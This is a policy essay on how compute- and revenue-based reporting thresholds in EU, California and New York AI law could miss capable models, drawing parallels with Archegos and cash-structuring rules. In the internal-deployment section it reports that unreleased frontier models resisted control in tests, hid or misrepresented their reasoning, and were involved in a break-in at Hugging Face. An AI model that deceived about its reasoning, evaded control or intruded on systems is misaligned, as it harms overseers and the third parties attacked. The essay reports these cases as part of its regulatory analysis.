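Most public counts come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates training compute from what developers disclose about a model's size, data or hardware. When a developer discloses little, the estimate depends on indirect evidence and can easily be wrong by more than the 10% that separated the example above from the EU's threshold.

The available reports of Epoch's figures also differ. In April 2026 Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a compliance website, put the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at 12. A month later, Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30 and labeled its evidence weak. Developers are unlikely to have released 18 such models in a month, so the two figures probably count different things. The higher number seems more plausible for a threshold that dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models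 to pass it within months.

The number of developers above 10^26 can only be estimated roughly. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used for leading models grew about fourfold a year, which is tenfold every 20 months. If the rest of the field keeps the same pace, about as many models will be above 10^26 at the start of 2028 as were above 10^25 in May 2026, or a little over 30. Fewer models should be above 10^26 today. Since the same few companies train most of the largest models, perhaps five to ten developers have passed 10^26, but that is a guess.

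Official lists should eventually improve on these estimates. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, and New York must publish the names of large frontier developers that file ownership statements. Both lists will usually omit developers that stay below the threshold or wrongly believe they are below it, although the Commission can designate a model and add it to its list.

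## How could a powerful AI system fall below the lines?

In finance, lending and leverage ended up outside the regulatory perimeter when new business started there, when firms changed a contract but kept the exposure, or when business moved to another kind of firm. Each of these has a rough counterpart in AI that can occur without any intent to avoid a law. A new model can reach a given ability with less training compute than lawmakers expected. Part of a model's ability can come from something other than its own training, such as longer reasoning or another model's answers. Or a developer can earn too little revenue to fall under the heavier duties, or use the model only in-house.

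### The same ability for less compute

Better algorithms and data lower the compute needed for a given ability every year, but nobody knows exactly how fast.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed a simple relationship:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were chosen because Meta trained the different sizes within each generation in the same way. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

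The result depends heavily on k. Two of the Llama generations imply a fall by a factor of 4 or 5 each year, and the third implies a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

Other recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how it averages the data. MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI, tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of ability. The rate at which that minimum falls is more relevant to a compute threshold, because the first capable model to fall below the threshold will be the one trained with the least compute. But the method relies on very few models, and Epoch AI notes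 that it has sometimes produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall in a year.

The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, before a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end of range | 2-fold | 40 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 15 months |
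| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to lower their thresholds, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

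Some evidence suggests that efficiency gains help small developers less than those with a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from a few changes whose benefits grow with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

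This is reassuring about very small models but much less so about models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The study's largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from there to 10^23. They also did not test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI suspects caused most of the recent gains.

### Three Chinese models near the thresholds

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes enough about its models for outsiders to estimate their training compute. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. For a model of this type, the usual formula counts only the parameters in use:

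6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3% below the EU's threshold. DeepSeek judged that the model's reasoning was three to six months behind that of the world's best models.

The estimate covers only the main training run, and later training may have taken the total above 10^25. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate them. The EU's guidelines leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model that teaches another, so some of the compute used to train the specialists might not count. An outsider can't tell which side of the threshold V4-Pro is on.

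A later DeepSeek model is further below it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses at most 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which works out at 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Before later training, it was about as good as V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and coding, with less than half the compute. The finished model matched leading American models on standard tests of agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to complete multi-step tasks. It still trailed them on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. That gap matters because helping someone build a biological weapon probably requires such knowledge.

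The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is easier to stay under. In 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places very close to the frontier at the time. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. The model uses 104 billion parameters at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page. Its main training run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. With 45 trillion tokens, the number used for V4.1-Flash, the total would be 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

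Kimi K3 was therefore probably above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's. A threshold of 10^26 already seems too high to cover every model near the frontier, and 10^25 seems to be starting to miss models a few months behind it. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold, but it has to notice the model first.

Newer models are not always trained with more compute, even at the largest companies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists an analysis concluding that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later training of a smaller model.

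### Longer reasoning

A model can also improve after training if it uses more compute on each answer, for instance by reasoning for longer or by trying many solutions and picking the best. Neither the EU nor the two states count the compute used to produce answers, called run-time or inference compute, toward their thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as "a governance of training".

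Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much this matters. Earlier research had suggested that a tenfold increase in run-time compute often helps about as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in training compute. Ord takes a value in between and counts each factor of ten at run time as 0.7 of a factor of ten in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and a user gives it 10,000 times the normal run-time compute:

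24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8

The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its actual training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would perform like a model above California's. The lower and upper values from the earlier research give a range of 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

A 10,000-fold increase is cheap for a single important task, though it would be unaffordable for every question from every user. If a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens, the longer one takes 10 million, about a millionth of the number of tokens that Ord assumes for training a model like GPT-4.

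The bigger limitation is that many models stop improving long before that point. Ord doubted that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute. The benefits also vary by task, and are largest for tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Some kinds of hacking are probably among these tasks, since an attack either works or fails.

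DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. By the usual formula, its smaller V4-Flash model took about a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute. When allowed to reason for longer, it performed about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tests, but it remained worse at recalling facts and at the hardest agentic tasks. Run-time compute can therefore replace only some training compute, and Ord's formula is best treated as a rough guide for tasks that benefit from long reasoning.

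Run-time compute is harder to supervise when the developer has published the model's parameters. Users can then run the model on their own chips for as long as they can pay, and neither the developer nor a regulator can see how much compute they use. Developers that choose to sign the EU's code of practice must update their reports to the Commission if more run-time compute materially changes what a model can do, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). But that applies only to models that already count as systemic risks.

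### Models built from other models

Epoch AI thinks a good part of the recent efficiency gains may come from training on other models' output. In an early case of distillation, the language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DistilBERT was tiny and did narrow tasks, so this is closer to a best case than a forecast.

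The EU's decision to leave out the teacher's compute is defensible. If the teacher is above the threshold and on the EU market, its provider already has to test and report on it. But those reports describe the teacher, and someone else may own the student.

Companies also continue training models that others have published. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a digital agency's blog post, says Moonshot's model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It also mentions that the compute was split one quarter to three quarters, apparently with the smaller share for Moonshot's model and the larger for Cursor's own training.

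If those figures are right, and the split applies to this version, Cursor used about 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the total was about 1.2 × 10^25. The finished model would then have been above the EU's threshold even though each company's share was below it, and someone would have to add the two figures to notice. A blog post is weak evidence for one model's compute, but the case at least shows that training after the main run can use most of the total compute. When Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore this later training, the most they knew of for a language model was about 14% of the main run's compute.

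### Models that stay inside the company

The strongest models may be ones that no outsider can use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, described models in internal use as the ones that outside researchers understand least. It also cited other experts who saw internal use as a possible loophole in laws on frontier AI.

Kwon and Casper explain why internal models may be riskier than the versions sold to customers. Companies often let their own researchers use versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's code, run experiments and start new training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Outsiders also have no chance to notice and publish problems.

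California and New York do address internal use. A large frontier developer must explain in its published safety plan how it assesses the risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the assessments.

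Neither law defines "extensively", though. A company could test a model for a few weeks, let some engineers rely on it and end up using it everywhere without making a clear decision to deploy it. The summaries don't have to include test results or other underlying data, so state officials have no independent way to check them. The public report on a new model is due only when the developer makes the model available to someone else.

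The boundary is less clear in the EU. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act covers most models in serious internal use, because it treats a model as on the market once the provider builds it into a working system, even for the provider's own use. They also read the research exemption as too narrow to cover using a model to speed up commercial AI development. No court appears to have tested either reading. Even if they are right, the code of practice requires detailed reports only for models that developers place on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures.

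Ord worried that companies could greatly improve their best models without anyone outside knowing. The EU's AI Act should reduce that risk, at least for the models it covers, because companies must notify the Commission before or soon after a model passes 10^25 FLOP. From this notice, the Commission learns that a large model is coming, but not what the model will be able to do.

By late 2026 this was a real problem. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Many employees no longer believed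 the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, but some of what these models can do is public. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for its own use of its models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

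Models like these are almost certainly above every compute threshold, and both companies earn far more than $500 million a year, so the reporting rules cover them. California should be receiving summaries of the risks, but the state keeps them confidential, so the public can't tell how closely they match what the employees told Axios. If the companies do keep their best models internal, the most detailed reporting duties won't apply to the models that worry their own staff most, because those duties begin at release.

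### Has any developer stayed below a threshold on purpose?

There does not appear to be a documented case of an AI developer deliberately keeping a model or its revenue below a legal threshold. But a developer could in principle arrange its work so that a duty does not apply, as financial firms have done.

V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3% below the EU's threshold, but this is not evidence of deliberate avoidance, because the estimate leaves out later training and DeepSeek had obvious commercial reasons to make an efficient model. A test for bunching just below the threshold would probably detect only blatant avoidance, because there are few models to count and their compute is uncertain. Epoch AI has identified only 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and the EU accepts a 30% error in a developer's own figure.

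Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, since a developer that trains with less compute normally ends up with a weaker and less dangerous model. This is true for a given training method, and it is a good reason to expect little deliberate avoidance by frontier companies, which want the strongest model they can get. But as methods improve, developers can still train capable models using less compute than the threshold.

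### Where the parallel with finance holds

The closest similarity between Archegos and AI is that the quantity regulators measure tracks the risk less closely over time. The 5% disclosure rule counted shares, and Archegos took its exposure through swaps. AI laws count training compute, while a growing part of what models can do comes from better data, longer reasoning and other models. Archegos chose swaps deliberately, but the gap in AI grows even if every developer obeys the law and wants to be covered, which makes it harder to prevent because there is no one to punish.

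Reports can also arrive too late in both fields. California and New York normally require summaries of internal risks every three months, the same interval as Form PF for large hedge fund advisers. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, giving it new tools and more training on the company's own code. By March it may be a very different system, although no single change was large enough to trigger a report under the company's own criteria. The revenue test is even slower, because a start-up whose sales begin to grow rapidly in January does not become a large frontier developer until the following January.

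This problem affects compute thresholds less. The compute used for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, while Archegos tripled its exposure in under twelve weeks. A regulator can also learn about a large training run before it starts.

In some cases, no one has all the relevant information. Each of Archegos's banks knew only about its own swaps with the firm. With a model like Composer 2.5, one company knows how much compute went into the original model, and another knows how much it added. The developer of a published model can't see how much run-time compute people use with it, and the owner of a teacher model may not know who has trained on its answers.

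### Where the parallel breaks down

Financial exposures at different lenders add up in a way that separate AI models do not. Credit Suisse's ViacomCBS position became so dangerous because other banks held several times as much of the stock for the same client. Two models trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each do not combine into one trained with 10^25. Capabilities belong to the individual model, so a regulator with access to it can test them directly, whereas measuring the client's total exposure would have required records from half a dozen banks.

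ESMA could find Archegos's swaps in its data because the banks on the other side had reported them. A company that trains and uses a model on its own chips has no such counterparty. If it rents the chips, the cloud provider has some record of the work, but the laws in the EU, California and New York don't require cloud providers to report it.

It also helps that the leading AI developers are few and well known, whereas nobody knows to within a thousand how many family offices exist. This advantage is shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If trends continue, Epoch expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast covers only models that developers announce, so it leaves out the ones described to Axios.

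Finally, reporting costs a leading developer very little compared with what a stronger model is worth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if reporting cost the company $10 million a year, that would be about 0.025% of this spending at an annual rate. A company in that position has no reason to train a weaker model to avoid reporting costs, but it might have one if a rule could delay a release by months.

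Smaller developers near the EU's threshold face a different choice. At $2 an hour for each chip, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $11 million. The duties that begin there include testing, security and risk assessment as well as reports, and if they cost even $1 million, they would add about 9% to the bill. American companies near the $25 million float threshold faced a similar burden. If bunching ever occurs below a compute threshold, it will probably be at the EU's, among AI developers well behind the frontier.

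## Can reporting rules be built so that risk does not collect below them?

Financial regulators have already tried most of the proposed remedies, and their longest record is with cash reporting. Since 1972 the US Treasury has required financial institutions to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers have split their deposits to stay under that threshold.

### Adding up the pieces

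Since 1987 the Treasury has required banks to combine all the cash that one person pays in, or that others pay in for that person, at any branch or cash machine on the same business day. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that banks therefore don't know in advance whose details they will need, since someone who deposits $4,000 in the morning may deposit $7,000 elsewhere in the afternoon. One large bank collects details from $500 upward, while three others read the rule differently and collect none below $10,000. Another bank had seen combined reports that named more than 750 parties. Some investigators told GAO that the largest reports mixed unrelated transactions and made the money harder to follow.

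Adding up figures across companies is harder still, because someone has to know which ones share an owner. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, many American companies were due to tell the Treasury who controlled them. A later GAO audit notes that the Treasury exempted all of them in March 2025. According to ABA Banking Journal (2026), GAO then asked the Treasury to look for ways to address the gaps, and the Treasury disagreed.

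California and New York add together the revenue of AI companies under common control, and New York also requires a statement of ownership. But only large frontier developers have to file that statement, so it won't reveal a group whose members each claim to be too small.

A rule can also count the exposure that a contract creates. Germany and France did this when they counted swaps toward the large stakes that investors must disclose, and the United States considered a similar approach in Rule 10B-1. The best evidence that this works comes from Spain and Portugal, where moving loans into a conduit did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold, and banks sponsored no conduits.

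The nearest AI equivalent is to count everything that contributed to a model's ability. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave out large parts of their work if the rules covered only the final training run or let them ignore discarded versions. The paper would also count the compute used to train a teacher model.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) goes further and proposes adjusting the total for techniques that save compute. The table applies the paper's figures to a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold.

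| Technique | Proposed adjustment | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | 6 × 10^24 if fine-tuning took 10^24 |
| Reusing another model, for instance by distillation | Assume a saving of up to 10-fold | Up to 5 × 10^25 |
| Enlarging a smaller trained model | Assume a saving of 20% to 76% | 6.3 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal run-time compute | Assume a saving of about 100-fold | About 5 × 10^26 |

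The fine-tuning proposal was meant for President Biden's order, and the EU and the two states already count later training. The other adjustments are much harder to write into law. An enlarged model could be well below the EU's threshold or at twice that level, depending on which end of the range the regulator chose. A developer can't know how much run-time compute its users will buy. If the EU multiplied every distilled model's compute by ten, the duties would begin at 10^24 FLOP for those models, which costs about $1.1 million in rented chips. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates of the savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

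### Banning the split

In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split a cash transaction "for the purpose of evading" a report (31 U.S.C. 5324, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). The ban also covers attempting to split a transaction or helping someone else do so, and it applies even if the money itself is legal. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the offender was also breaking another law or if the splitting was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

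Whether it is a crime to keep a deposit below the reporting threshold depends on the purpose. A shop that earned $11,000 and held back $2,000 to avoid the report has committed a crime, but its bank records look the same as those of a shop that deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what it earned.

The tax authorities often did not find out which kind of shop they were dealing with. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, examined 278 investigations in which the source of the money was known and found that it was legal in 91% of them. The owners ran businesses such as jewelry stores, restaurants and gas stations. Agents generally relied on the pattern of deposits and seized the money before asking about it. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations, and the inspector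 general mostly found no sign that anyone had checked them. The government took $17.3 million in 231 cases where the money was legal and there was no tax violation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017). In October 2014 the tax authorities changed their policy to pursue only illegal money except in unusual circumstances.

An AI version of the ban would forbid developers from splitting a training run between two companies, or leaving a stage out of the total, to stay below a threshold. It would work in a case as blatant as Archegos, whose daily reports on the 5% level would have been good evidence of intent. Most AI cases would be more like the shop with $9,000, because every developer wants to train with less compute. A regulator that treated a total just under 10^25 as suspicious would be punishing developers for efficiency. Banks must also tell the Treasury when they suspect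 splitting, but no one has a similar duty to report a suspicious training run.

As a gentler measure, the Treasury can also order businesses in a particular area to report smaller transactions when it has reason to think this would prevent evasion. In 2025 it cut the threshold to $200 for money transmitters and similar firms in some districts near the Mexican border, then raised it to $1,000 after protests and a lawsuit. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the whole system, says the order badly hurt small businesses. Still, a temporary local threshold lets a regulator see transactions below the usual one without lowering it for everybody.

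### Designating a firm below the line

The Dodd-Frank Act gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council the power to put a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten the financial system. In principle, the Council could use this power on a firm that no reporting threshold covers. But it has designated only four companies, all huge, and one of them, the insurer MetLife, persuaded a court to cancel its designation in 2016. The Council has designated no company for more than a decade, and the last companies lost their designations during the first Trump administration, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

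In March 2026 the Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed to deal with risky activities before designating individual companies. Under the proposal, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), it would designate a company only if that approach could not, or did not, deal adequately with the risk (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the U.S. Treasury's announcement that the Council would return to this order of priorities.

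Starting with activities rather than firms makes sense when many firms do the same dangerous thing, because supervising only one of them sends the business to the others. But it would have suited Archegos poorly, because total return swaps were an ordinary activity and the danger came from the combined size of one firm's positions.

The European Commission's power to designate an AI model below 10^25 FLOP looks easier to use. Designation brings much lighter duties than supervision by a central bank, so a provider has less reason to go to court. The evidence is also easier to get. The Commission can test a published model without the developer's help, whereas the Council would have needed confidential contracts to understand Archegos. An independent panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a model.

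So far this is an advantage only in theory. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold, and it can't test a model that a company keeps to itself. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is close to the threshold and has published parameters, would be a natural first case.

### Reports from the other side of the deal

ESMA could reconstruct some of Archegos's positions because the banks had reported them. Cash reports also come from the bank rather than the customer. Having banks report protects the data from clients who lie, and puts the cost of reporting on a few large firms that already keep records.

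*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes a similar role for cloud companies, which would secure their systems, keep records, check who their customers are and sometimes cut off a customer who broke the rules. Providers already have most of the information this requires. They can often tell from technical data about a job whether it is a large training run and how much compute it used, without reading the customer's data or code.

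Governments have proposed such rules but adopted few of them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training certain powerful models. It does not appear to have issued a final rule. A California bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

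Even with a rule in force, a developer that used several providers would recreate the problem of Archegos's banks. Suppose it does its main training run at one provider, reinforcement learning at another and synthetic data generation at a third:

| Provider | Work | Compute it can see |
|---|---|---|
| A | Main training run | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| B | Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| C | Private synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
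| | Total under the EU's rules | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The model is above the EU's threshold, but if providers had to report only jobs above 10^25, none of them would file a report. Lowering their threshold to 10^24 would produce three reports, but someone would still have to discover that the three customers were the same developer and that the three jobs belonged to one model.

Derivatives reports solve the first half of this problem by using a standard code for each company. Cloud reports would need the same company codes, a code for each model, and an authority with access to all the reports. If the providers were in different countries, their governments would also have to share data. A lack of such sharing after Brexit limited what ESMA could see of Archegos.

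Cloud reports would also miss developers that train on their own chips. The 2023 American order dealt with this by requiring owners of very large clusters to report them, and a new law could do the same. Another problem is that Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing and build AI models, so they would be reporting on some of their competitors.

### Choosing a measure that lasts

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed in 54 years, which shows how a fixed threshold can become outdated. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculates that the adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. congress.wiki's *Streamline Act* page describes a Senate bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it every five years. A House committee has approved the U.S. House of Representatives'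 *H.R. 1799* (2025), which would also update it. According to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026), the official in charge of the reports told lawmakers in July 2026 that the Treasury might act by itself.

A cash threshold can be adjusted using a price index, but a compute threshold has no comparable index. Better training methods are a reason to lower the compute threshold, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Lawmakers have to decide whether to cover every model above a certain ability or only the most advanced ones.

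A threshold that tracks ability would have to fall very quickly. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement each year, 10^25 would become 10^23 after two years, which is the level at which the EU starts treating a model as general-purpose.

Regulators could avoid the problem by testing what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) saw promise in thresholds based on test results but also practical difficulties, and advised lawmakers to plan for changing what a threshold measures as well as its level. A test needs a finished model, and the result depends on who runs it. When Archegos exceeded its limit in Credit Suisse's simulated crash, the bank switched to a milder simulation. A developer whose own tests decided whether it had to report would also be tempted to choose easier ones, so outsiders would have to do the testing.

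Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose placing the duties on large developers rather than on particular models or uses, with spending on AI as a possible test of size. Much of a model's ability now comes from outside the main training run, and Caputo (2025) argues that rules based on pretraining weaken as developers find other ways to improve their models. A duty on the whole company would cover those other methods, as well as models it never releases.

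A $500 million spending threshold would miss efficient developers. At $2 an hour per chip, a company could rent enough computing for about 45 training runs of 10^25 FLOP before it had spent that much. The threshold would also miss a small firm that adapts someone else's published model. Financial regulation has long had the same weakness, since family offices fell outside the regulatory perimeter because of the type of entity they were, regardless of their activities.

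So a reform that looks at companies first would take AI law in the opposite direction from the Council's proposal for American finance. Both could be right, because thousands of firms can trade the same derivative, but so few companies can train the most advanced models that a regulator can realistically supervise them by name. There is no consensus yet. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that AI rules mostly agree on what developers should do but differ on exactly what they should govern.

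### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a different number. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, the calculation starts with the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over all N tokens

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, its loss is 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

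On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he published OpenAI's own scores. Developers would not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the measure on November 30. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

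This would limit what companies may build, which is much stricter than a duty to report. But the same number could trigger a report, and it would fix one serious fault of compute thresholds. When a developer makes the main training run more efficient, the run uses the same compute or less, but the perplexity still reflects the improvement.

Perplexity takes no account of later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity threshold set just beyond GPT-4 might have treated all the models in between as roughly the same.

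Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

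A perplexity limit could be easy to game, because a model's loss is infinite if it gives any token that appears a probability of zero. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but companies could find subtler ones, such as changing how they divide text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues think outside experts would need to read the training code and data. They still favor a perplexity limit, because it would slow progress somewhat and others could improve it later.

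The main question is how much a cap would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The best of these models gained 13.3 points a year on a standard index of capabilities. With perplexity held constant, the gain was 6.9 points a year, or 52% as much (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading closed models, a cap would at most halve the rate of progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies would put more effort into whatever the cap left out.

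The two companies are closer than the headlines suggest. Pachocki listed the proposal's neglect of later training among its problems, and Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. The objections matter less for a reporting rule than for a limit, because a company has far more reason to disguise a model to avoid having to stop training it than to avoid filling in a form. A law could require a report when a model passes either a compute or a perplexity threshold, though it would still need auditors.

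### The case against a wider perimeter

Any of these remedies would produce more reports, and cash reporting shows how many can go unread. American financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports between fiscal years 2014 and 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the government's main search system. Banks can exempt some low-risk customers, but larger banks told GAO that they seldom do, because an exemption costs more and carries more legal risk than filing another report.

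Critics and investigators draw opposite conclusions from such figures. Only 9.2% of the tax authorities' criminal investigations started from a cash report, according to another article by the Cato Institute (2026). The investigators say in CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* that they use cash reports and related filings in nearly every case, and that 98% of those prosecuted in such cases are convicted. Both claims can be true, because a large archive is useful once an investigator has a name to search for, just as ESMA's data were useful after Archegos had failed. It is much less useful for spotting trouble early, which is the purpose of reports on leverage or on powerful AI models.

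AI regulators would start with far fewer reports. Reports on even several hundred models a year would be manageable if the agency had staff who could understand them. The burden on small developers is a more serious objection, because a report costs a small company as much as a large one.

Confidentiality also limits what regulators can ask for. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's scores because they show competitors where the company stands. Confidential filing would remove most of that concern, as it does for Form PF, but a government database of who is training what, and where, would be an obvious target for spies. The Corporate Transparency Act required rules against misuse of its ownership data for similar reasons.

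When a threshold moves, firms can also stay just below the new one. There are usually many more small firms than large ones, so a lower threshold tends to have more firms near it, and the regulator knows less about each. Dividing the duties into steps should help. By Alvero and colleagues' formula for banks, firms would shrink half as far to avoid each of four equal steps as to avoid one large step, although they could do so at four points instead of one. The EU already has two steps, at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, so the provider of a model just below the higher one must normally still document the model. California and New York require nothing under these laws from a developer just below 10^26 FLOP.
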